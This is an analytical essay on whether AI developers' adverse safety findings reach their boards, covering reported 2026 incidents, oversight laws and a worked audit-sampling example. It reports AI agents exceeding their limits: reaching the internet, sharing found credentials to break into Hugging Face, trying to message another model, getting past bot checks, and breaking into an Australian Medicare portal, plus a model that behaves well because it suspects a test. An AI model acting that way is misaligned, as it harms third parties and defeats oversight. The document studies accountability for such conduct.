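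Leopold Aschenbrenner, the safety researcher who later sent the board a memo about espionage, thought OpenAI was doing too little to keep foreign governments out. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, he warned internally in 2023 that the Chinese authorities might gain access to its technology. OpenAI answered that it appreciated his concerns, that they hadn't led to his departure, and that it disagreed with claims he had made since. In SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, the company's position is that management considered the risk and simply reached a different conclusion.

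According to these accounts, the directors received the warning, so a better channel would have changed little. The public doesn't know how they responded. The memo and the minutes of the next board meeting would show whether they discussed the warning and, if they accepted management's view, why.

Other OpenAI employees apparently shared Aschenbrenner's concerns. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reported in November 2026, citing five unnamed people, that staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. One complaint was that anyone who could open the company's code could also see the technical details of many projects. Some employees left these conversations believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

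One of the article's sources said that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security. That was more than three and a half years after the earliest warnings. OpenAI may have done a lot in between. According to Mediafax, it replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access. A spokeswoman said the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the program was working. It isn't clear whether management acted in August because of the old warnings or because of the attack on Hugging Face.

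### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI did not work out until July 20, four days later, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Dünya's *OpenAI çalışanları güvenlik risklerine karşı uyarmış* summarizes OpenAI's August 26 report. The main model involved was a research-only model that OpenAI called Internal Model 1. An agent exceeded its limits and reached the internet to succeed in a test. One agent found 14 credentials that gave access to parts of Hugging Face and shared them with other agents, which then ran code on the company's servers and reached private data.

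OpenAI's researchers later investigated the attack by reading the reasoning the models had written as they worked, Hindustan Times reports. That evidence existed from the beginning, but nothing published shows that anyone at OpenAI had read it before Hugging Face went public. This looks like a failure to detect the attack rather than a manager suppressing a finding.

OpenAI took 37 days from July 20 to publish its report, and METR's outside inquiry had only limited access. In late September, a group of engineers and researchers published further details, including that the agents had tried to message Anthropic's Claude and used other AI models to get past a website's bot checks. OpenAI may not have known about these events in August, or may have left them out of the report. The internal timeline as it stood on August 26 would show which happened, and whether the directors had received a fuller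 version than the public.

### The emails about monitoring

Top executives may also have been warned before the attack. On September 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed them months earlier, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. According to the article, which DT Next carried as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time.

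Reporters saw the messages, so there is strong evidence that the warning reached executives. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterward comes only from the employees, whom The Times didn't name. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. He also said it had slowed some development and needed to improve its security faster. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, a conflict of interest that the article discloses.

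The article doesn't identify the executives who replied, but it reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman wasn't closely involved. The warning may therefore have stopped one level below the chief executive, with people who had the authority to deal with it. Whether they should have sent it to the board depends on how specific it was. Executives often receive general requests for more monitoring, but a warning that nobody was watching the internet traffic from this test would have described a particular danger.

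If the employees did describe that danger, the failure to detect the attack in July began with a decision in the spring or earlier. Managers who decline to pay for monitoring can later truthfully say that they didn't know. A checker should therefore trace requests for tests and monitoring as well as results, especially refused requests. We can only guess whether the monitoring these two employees wanted would have caught the agents.

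Outside researchers also had trouble getting their reports to the right people. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, said that his team's report of a serious flaw stalled in OpenAI's official program for such reports. After he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly, the report reached the right engineers and OpenAI fixed the flaw. A trace should therefore record how a report arrived as well as whether it did, because other researchers may not have personal contacts at the company.

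### The Medicare portal

The best-documented case occurred in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, when OpenAI asked an experimental agent to look into medical spending in Australia. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government body and then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records.

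In November an Australian minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to build a timeline, the source for most of the table below. The table's entries for the meeting with Altman and the first call to OpenAI come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting. The dates are Australian.

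| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| Early September | Altman meets Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister, who says Altman didn't mention it |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| September 11 | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
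| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the flaw |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office has been informed |
| September 22 | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |

KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the break-in to July 18. This is probably a mistake, since OpenAI and the tabled documents both date it to June.

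Apparently nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in for up to 54 days. The company found it only because the attack on Hugging Face led it to search billions of earlier agent runs. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before it wrote to Australia. With a better monitor, OpenAI would have found the break-in sooner, but the delay in writing to Australia depended only on OpenAI deciding to send an email.

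OpenAI explained in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on October 6 that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Investigators can label an early notice as incomplete, since they often learn that their first account was wrong.

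The tabled documents come from the Australian side, so they can't show who inside OpenAI learned of the break-in between August 12 and September 10. When Altman met Marles, either he knew and didn't mention it, or a security finding about a foreign government still hadn't reached the chief executive some three weeks after his staff recorded it. He knew that something of the kind was possible. Kanchwala reports in *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'* that when Altman was asked in late July whether OpenAI's models might have hacked other systems, he answered that there could be some. The first message that told him about Medicare would settle the question, as would the first paper on it that went to the board's Safety and Security Committee, if there was one.

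The public record allows one comparison of wording. In its email of September 10, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed "patient-level records, personal information or credentials". IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces a later company statement that includes credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have discovered this after sending the email, or "credentials" may have meant different things in the two texts. The internal record from August is the document to ask for, because if it already mentioned credentials, someone weakened the finding before it left the company.

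Australia's reporting line was slow too. The email went to an agency with a security center that works around the clock, but it arrived in an inbox that staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. To make sure a warning arrives, a developer has to call someone who can act on it and confirm that the person has understood.

### David Robinson's essay

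In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He resigned in late 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

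Few people are better placed than a former OpenAI safety employee to know whether managers rewrote safety reports, but the passages quoted in the press are about pace and rigor. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* describes his objection to releasing systems and fixing them when problems appear. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* adds his worry, which METR had also raised, that models may behave well only during tests. If he is right, every director could receive an accurate copy of a report and still be wrongly reassured.

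His essay is therefore weak evidence that findings failed to reach the board. It would be more useful to ask him, for each of the 12 launches, which version he considered finished and whether the board received it.

### Meta's research on children

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before a US Senate subcommittee about children's safety in the company's virtual reality products. The case concerns who controlled an internal finding, although the products aren't frontier AI models. Sattizahn described an interview with a family in Germany in which a teenager said that strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. He testified that his superiors ordered the recording and notes deleted. The researchers also accused Meta's lawyers of screening and sometimes blocking sensitive research.

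Meta called the allegations nonsense and said that critics had selected leaked documents to create a false story. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on subjects including the safety of young people. That is good evidence against the charge that Meta had stopped studying the subject, but it is irrelevant to whether somebody deleted this interview.

Tracing depends on the original records, so a deletion of this kind would defeat it. The checker can instead look for signs that records are missing. If a company scheduled and paid for 30 interviews but holds 28 transcripts, she should ask about the other two. An AI company's computing bills can be used the same way, because a test that used a thousand hours of computing should have left a result somewhere.

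### Findings that changed a decision

OpenAI's announcements are the best evidence that findings sometimes reach decision makers. Reuters reported that on August 7, 2026, the company announced it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. Somebody had assessed the model and told people with the authority to pause the work, who did so before they were certain that Astra had reached that level.

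In late September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet. The company paused training of its most advanced models. DT Next reports that on September 28 OpenAI announced it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns raised by its own researchers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that the model had failed its safety evaluations. Holding back a flagship model is expensive, so the decision is hard to dismiss as merely symbolic.

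Both decisions came after the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra four days after Australia's prime minister publicly rebuked the company. Without that pressure, executives might have treated the same results differently. A checker could test this by finding out whether equally bad results from before July 2026 ever delayed a launch. She would also want the date of GPT-6.1 Astra's first failed evaluation. If the executives stopped the release within days, the reporting line worked well. If they had known for two months, the results alone probably didn't persuade them.

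### Failing to detect and failing to pass on

| Case | Where the information seems to have stopped | Best public evidence | Record that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Between the chief executive and the directors | Sworn testimony about a related conversation; the directors' statement | The safety board's files beside the directors' papers |
| Aschenbrenner's memo | It reached the board; the response is unknown | His own account; company statements; unnamed sources | Minutes of the next board meeting |
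| Hugging Face | In logs that nobody had read | Company report; the victim's disclosure | OpenAI's internal timeline |
| Emails about monitoring | With the executives who received them | Messages that reporters saw | The full exchange, and any note to the board |
| Medicare portal | In the logs, then inside OpenAI | Government documents; company statements | The internal record from August |
| Robinson's essay | No specific finding to trace | A named former employee | The final draft for each of 12 launches |
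| Meta's research | With the researchers' superiors and lawyers | Testimony to the Senate | Interview schedules beside stored transcripts |
| Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra | It reached people who acted on it | Company statements | Dates of the first bad results |

An independent channel can only pass on what someone has already found. In late June, the only trace of the Medicare break-in was among billions of agent runs, so it wouldn't have helped if the tester with the practice network could have contacted every OpenAI director directly. The company needed better monitoring. It had the finding from August 12, and an auditor or embedded evaluator with access to the security team's records could then have asked why the company hadn't told Australia.

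Companies have some reason to describe a failure to pass information on as a failure to detect the problem, because not knowing seems less blameworthy. The date an employee first recorded the problem usually shows which failure occurred. Information Age could separate the delay in detecting the Medicare incident from the delay in reporting it because the documents gave such a date. However, they show only that OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, so the company may have known about it for longer than 29 days.

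### Why these cases give no rate

We can't tell from the known cases whether most adverse findings fail to reach decision makers. Failures become public mostly through leaks, lawsuits and complaints from governments, and successes when a company announces them. Nobody outside the companies knows how many cases of either kind remain hidden.

Suppose two companies each produce 200 adverse findings in a year. The first fails to deliver 20 of them to its decision makers, and the second fails to deliver 100. At each company, reporters learn of five undelivered findings, and the company announces three that were delivered. Outsiders therefore see eight findings at each company, 63% of which never reached decision makers, but the true rates are 10% at the first company and 50% at the second.

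If a company loses L findings and delivers D, and these become public with probabilities p and q respectively, failures will make up about Lp / (Lp + Dq) of the public cases. Outsiders can count only the public cases, so they would need p and q to estimate the true failure rate. Both probabilities depend on factors such as how frightened the employees are and how much the company likes publicity.

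These probabilities also change over time. Former employees described OpenAI's old security problems to reporters after the company found a recording device in an executive conference room in October 2026. The warnings were already years old, and without the device they might have stayed private. The Medicare break-in came to light because OpenAI was looking for incidents like the one at Hugging Face. One scandal can lead to the discovery of several others, which makes a company seem to have suddenly got worse.

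Although OpenAI dominates the cases here, the list also does not show that it is worse than its competitors at passing findings upward. The Times reported that OpenAI's models were involved in the largest known number of worrying incidents, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems. OpenAI has been through a public trial and a parliamentary inquiry, and many of its former employees talk to the press. Another company may have fewer leaks because it has fewer failures or because its staff are more obedient.

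The checker could estimate how often findings are lost by tracing a random sample from the test records. In the earlier example, eight of 20 randomly chosen findings had lost their numbers, so her best estimate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 64%. That range is wide, but even the low end would be alarming. If all 20 had arrived intact, the company could still be losing up to about 14% of its findings. To show with the same confidence that it loses fewer than 5%, she would have to trace 59 findings and find no losses.

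Even if every sampled finding had reached the decision makers, the check would cover only findings that somebody had recorded. A sample drawn from OpenAI's list of adverse findings in July 2026 would have missed the Medicare break-in, so the checker should also read a random selection of raw agent logs herself.

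## What the law lets an outsider demand

An outsider needs a developer's permission to draw her own sample from its test records, unless a law entitles her to see them. US state laws mainly make developers publish documents, although Illinois will also require a yearly audit. The European Commission can demand internal documents and access to a model. None of these laws lets an ordinary citizen read an internal safety report, so the outsider has to be an auditor or an official.

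For each law, a checker should find out who may inspect, what they may see, whether they can question staff, who receives the result, when the rule applies, and what happens to a developer that refuses.

### Published documents in California and New York

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with every new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks and what they found. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, written before the bill became law, also lists duties to report safety incidents within 15 days and to share internal assessments with the state in confidence. These assessments cover risks from a developer's own use of its models, and the developer normally sends the state a summary of them every three months.

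In the practice network example, a summary left out the numbers. SB 53 gives officials no routine way to see the report a summary is based on. California's Attorney General could demand the report in an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one.

The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Reporting "limited success on network attacks" would probably be allowed, but a developer might break the law by publishing that a filter was in place as a mitigation when nobody had tested it. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

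In 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed a version of SB 53 that would have required annual outside audits. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the auditing field time to develop. The final law has no such requirement.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act doesn't require independent audits either, and it has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Akerman, another law firm, points out that neither state has a clear mechanism for checking whether a developer follows its own framework, so under both laws outsiders have to rely on what the company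 writes for them.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The bill had passed the state's House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits start a year later for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

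Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the rules on safety frameworks and disclosures. The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for this, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid taking notes or making copies.

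This audit can cover internal reporting. A company's framework must describe how it reviews risk assessments when deciding to launch a model or use one extensively inside the company, and the company must follow that framework. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. She could plausibly argue that she needs the tester's original report, the later summaries and the board papers. The company might reply that the final risk assessment is enough, and the outcome would then depend heavily on how "reasonably" is interpreted.

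The act doesn't expressly give the auditor the power to question staff. If the company refuses interviews, she can still record the refusal in her report, which must describe her methods and the information she reviewed. If she gets interviews and governance records, her audit might reach the second of the four AI Assurance Levels.

The company receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Officials who ask for access can still get a redacted version. The company must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows.

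The act doesn't require the company to give the audit report to its directors, even though the company must share employees' anonymous reports with them every quarter. A board should instruct the auditor to send it the full version of the audit report.

The company also chooses and pays the auditor, as the industrial plants in Gujarat did before the trial there. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient.

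A yearly audit might not find the tester's missing count until months after the launch. If the company's framework included the limit of five successes, the auditor would have to report the launch as a material deviation.

A company that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The act sets no separate penalty for withholding a single document, so the Attorney General would have to argue that an audit done without that document didn't meet the law's requirements. Nobody else can bring that case, because the act rules out private lawsuits, according to Wilson Sonsini.

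Illinois also requires a report within 72 hours of a "critical safety incident". Most categories of such incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal probably wouldn't have qualified.

### California's approved auditors

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026, regulates auditors instead. It requires a state agency to develop criteria by January 1, 2028, for approving "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines the audits as assessments of "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Such an audit could cover every step in reporting, from the test log to the board.

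But no developer has to hire one of these organizations. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the August 24 amendments that made this explicit and removed a proposed state commission on AI safety. Under the amendments, an auditor gets only the access that a company chooses to grant by contract, and the company faces no consequences for refusing.

Developers also have less incentive to volunteer for an audit than they would have had under an earlier version of the law. That version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts in injury lawsuits presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence. The change is probably better for injured people, since a leniently granted certificate could have protected a careless company.

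AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to MLex (2026). It also bans accepting a job with the audited company during the audit, protects auditors' employees who blow the whistle, and allows removal from the register for violations, according to a legislative summary from CalMatters. These rules would help a board choose an auditor, but they don't give the auditor access to the company. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit", with more requirements to follow.

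### What the European Commission can ask for

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026.

Article 91 lets the Commission require a developer to hand over the documentation the Act prescribes and any other information needed to judge compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, its AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission demand fixes or require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

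The words "any other information" matter most for internal reporting, because they could let the Commission request the tester's report, the one-page summary and the paper that went to the directors, if it explained why it needed them. The articles on general-purpose models don't expressly let officials interview employees or search an office. Officials can send the company written questions, but the company will choose who answers them.

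The penalty for refusing is far higher than in the American laws. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so an executive who sends the Commission a softened summary risks a fine for the company. However, the findings go to the Commission, which has to protect trade secrets, so the public may learn little.

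### The EU code and internal assurance

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. In its chapter on safety and security, signatories promise to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or another suitable independent body, that the company assesses and reduces serious risks adequately. The code's example is a head of internal audit, who should have the support of an internal audit team or something equivalent.

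The code therefore comes closer than the state laws to requiring the kind of team that no frontier developer is known to have. The words "or equivalent" give a company wide discretion over how to comply, so a checker should ask each signatory who holds the role, who can dismiss that person, and when they last reported to the board.

Signatories also send the AI Office a report on a model's risks, normally before launching the model in the EU, and include any available reports from outside evaluators. Outsiders must test the model unless the company can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe, or has searched early and found nobody qualified. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so failed searches could become a common excuse for skipping outside tests. An evaluator who tests the model doesn't gain a right to see what the directors read.

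OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company can't be fined just for breaking the code, but it loses its easiest way to show compliance, and the Commission may request information under Article 91.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page document. Each company agrees to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, to "empower an internal team" that checks these controls, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Each also agrees to designate an independent board committee that receives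 reports from the auditors and the teams operating the controls.

On paper, this is a better reporting line than any of the American laws require. Directors would hear from the people who run the controls as well as from those who audit them. But the accord doesn't prohibit executives from editing the reports before directors see them. It also gives the auditor no right to particular documents or interviews, and sets no deadline or penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor or testing method, and the companies will develop standards among themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes part of the deal as "police yourselves".

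There has been little follow-up on whether the companies are keeping their promises. On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That report would be due in early February 2027, but the task does not require the officials to inspect any company's controls. Until somebody inspects them, the most useful document to request is the first auditor's report that each board committee received under the accord, with its date.

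| Instrument | Who may inspect | What they may see | Can they question staff? | Who receives the result | When it applies | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | State officials, but only what the company files | Published documents; confidential summaries | No routine power | The state and the public | Since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | State officials, but mainly what the company files | Published documents; incident reports | No routine power | The state and the public | From January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
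| SB 315, Illinois | An auditor the company hires | Materials "reasonably necessary" | No express power | The company; redacted copies for the state and the public | Audits from January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 813, California | An auditor, if the company wants one | Whatever the contract allows | Only by contract | Depends on the contract | Criteria due by January 2028 | None |
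| EU AI Act | The Commission or its experts | Internal information, the model, source code | No express power | The Commission | Enforceable since August 2026 | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators | Enough to test the model | No express power | The AI Office | Since August 2025, for signatories | Harder to show compliance |
| White House accord | An auditor the company chooses | Unspecified | Unspecified | A board committee | Since September 2026 | None in law |

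### What a compulsory inquiry adds

An investigator with the power to compel testimony can question the tester, her team lead and the executive separately and under oath, then compare their answers with their emails. The Presidential Commission on the Challenger accident worked in much the same way, which is why the public knows who stopped the engineers' warning.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several frontier developers, an agency official confirmed on September 30, 2026, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The FTC can order a company to produce documents and answer written questions, and it can take sworn testimony. If the company refuses, the FTC must ask a court to enforce the order, and defying the court can be contempt.

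The FTC's focus on deception suits this problem well because its investigators have to compare what a company told the public with what its own staff found. But the FTC may have no case if executives ignored a warning without misleading anyone outside the company. It also normally keeps investigations confidential until it sues or settles, so a board shouldn't wait for the results.

Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company can answer a senator's letter vaguely because it is only a request, but refusing a committee's subpoena can lead to proceedings for contempt of Congress. Anyone relying on OpenAI's answers should therefore find out whether it received a letter or a subpoena. One advantage of congressional inquiries is that committees often publish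 what they find, as the House did with Boeing's internal survey.

Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose similar evidence. California's case against OpenAI should allow the state's lawyers to request internal records and question witnesses, although OpenAI can contest the requests and withhold privileged documents. All these inquiries usually begin after something has gone wrong, so they are better at explaining why a finding was lost than at getting it to the directors before a launch.

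### Anthropic's draft federal bill

A federal law could replace much of this. In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft bill among members of Congress. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which relays the report, the bill would have independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically assess developers and their models. Companies could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a catastrophe of about the scale SB 53 covers would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

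The department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to order the model stopped, and the draft would bar any other federal agency from halting it independently. Wiblin objects that each order would expire after 45 days and that the government would have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work.

The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Illinois would lose its audits, possibly before the first one took place, and California and New York would lose most of their disclosure rules. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress* contrasts this with Anthropic's position in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Anthropic can answer that it proposed a federal law, so the dispute is over whether the draft is strong enough to justify overriding the state rules.

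Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative language, and that any override of state law should be narrow and achieve a stronger national policy. The draft would let states keep their whistleblower laws, their protections for children and their common law on liability. Cimino also argued that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that leaves both state and federal regulation unconstrained.

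Anthropic's draft would help someone checking internal reports through its provisions on auditors' access to information, which Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thought were better than those in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. The draft would also employ auditors continuously. In comments collected by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock added that the access provision might conflict with the constitutional limits on searches. He found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act on the government's powers to write rules and order an emergency shutdown, though he saw a case for weaker emergency powers if a president might abuse them against a company he disliked.

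A federal evaluator with continuous access could be more useful than an auditor who visits once a year in Illinois, so the critics have a weaker case about inspections than about the power to stop a model. But Congress can spare companies duplicate audits without banning state ones. Illinois already lets a developer comply through a federal regime that the state has designated as equivalent, provided the regime includes independent audits. It would be a mistake to remove state audits as a fallback before anyone has seen the federal evaluators at work.

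Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part on state law. Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. No known published text contains these changes. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic AI risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The clause on evaluators is the one to read first when Anthropic's revision appears, because a state that may set standards for evaluators but can't require a company to admit them would have little more power than California has under SB 813.

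## A worked example: checking one risk report from test log to board minutes

A checker with access to a developer's records still has to decide which ones to read and how far to trust them. This example shows how that works at Larkfield, an invented developer that employs the tester from the practice network example. All the numbers about Larkfield are illustrative.

On March 16, the safety committee of Larkfield's board received a risk report and approved the launch of the model she had tested. Larkfield launched it on March 20. Company rules required an appendix to the report to list every adverse finding with its score and limit. In April the committee hires an outside checker to find out whether the appendix did so. The committee chose and pays the checker, only the committee can dismiss her, and no manager can veto her verdict. Of the five tests of independence, the checker does worst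 on control of information, because managers still hold most of what she needs.

### Building the list of findings

The launch office, which works for the executive who ran the launch, offers the checker a list of adverse findings. She sets the list aside unopened and starts with the raw test logs, which record 212 tests up to March 12, the last day the risk report covers. In 37 of those tests, the score crossed a limit or the tester flagged a problem.

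The logs hold only what somebody recorded, so she compares them with the company's computing bills, which show 214 test runs, two more than the logs. A tester explains that one of the two crashed as it started and that a colleague stopped the other halfway, because the first results were bad and a newer version of the model was due the next day. She adds the stopped run to the list, then two more findings from interviews, which bring the total to 40. One is a result that somebody reported only in a chat message. The other is a good score that the tester doesn't believe, because the model wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a test.

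She notes beside each finding which claim in the risk report it affects. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a real document of the same kind, divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, including that the company has considered the right threats. A finding that fits none of a report's claims deserves a closer look, because the report may have had no place for it.

Using the launch office's list would have been quicker, but it could have made the check worthless. If two of 40 findings had never reached the committee and the office had left both off its list, the checker would have missed them whether she traced five of the 38 listed findings or all of them.

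Auditors have the same problem with missing entries. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, says that an auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones and has to sample from a source that includes them. To look for sales missing from the accounts, for example, she can start with the shipping documents. A reviewer looking for tests missing from a risk report can likewise start with the developer's test logs and computing bills.

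### Why she traces 31 of the 40

The checker decides that she wants a 95% chance of catching at least one dropped finding if Larkfield dropped two of the 40. She will miss both only if both are among the findings she doesn't trace. If she traces n findings at random, the chance that the first dropped finding is among the rest is (40 − n)/40. Given that, the chance that the second is there too is (39 − n)/39. She multiplies the two:

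- With 30 traced, she misses both with probability 10/40 × 9/39, or 5.8%.
- With 31 traced, she misses both with probability 9/40 × 8/39, or 4.6%.

So she needs 31. *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, gives a shortcut for a pocket calculator, designed to check election results for tampering. For n items, b bad ones and a desired confidence of c, the sample size is (n − (b − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/b)), rounded up. Here that is 39.5 × 0.776, or 30.7, so the shortcut also gives 31.

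The calculation is different for a developer with thousands of adverse findings. If it drops 5% of them, each finding the checker draws has a 95% chance of being one that arrived, and this hardly changes as she draws more. The chance of drawing n findings and catching nothing is 0.95ⁿ. That is 5.1% after 58 draws and 4.8% after 59, so she needs 59 to bring it below 5%. FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a table from the US agency that inspects meat, gives the same answer. If the company drops only 1%, the table gives 300.

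A small company needs 31 traces out of 40 and a huge one only 59 out of thousands, because 5% of 40 is just two dropped findings, which are easy to miss, while 5% of several thousand is hundreds. Aslam and colleagues therefore criticize rules that set the sample at a fixed percentage, such as California's requirement to audit 1% of precincts.

They also suggest choosing b by asking how few bad items would change the outcome. In an election, that number depends on the margin of victory. In a launch decision, a single finding may be enough. To have a 95% chance of catching one dropped finding out of 40, the checker would have to trace 38. With only 40 findings, she might as well trace them all if she has time. Larkfield's committee wants a first answer within two weeks, so she begins with 31 drawn at random. She would also trace any finding that crossed a launch limit, even if it wasn't drawn.

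The 95% figure holds only if she recognizes every dropped finding she traces. If she recognizes only nine in ten, her chance of catching at least one of the two falls to 91%.

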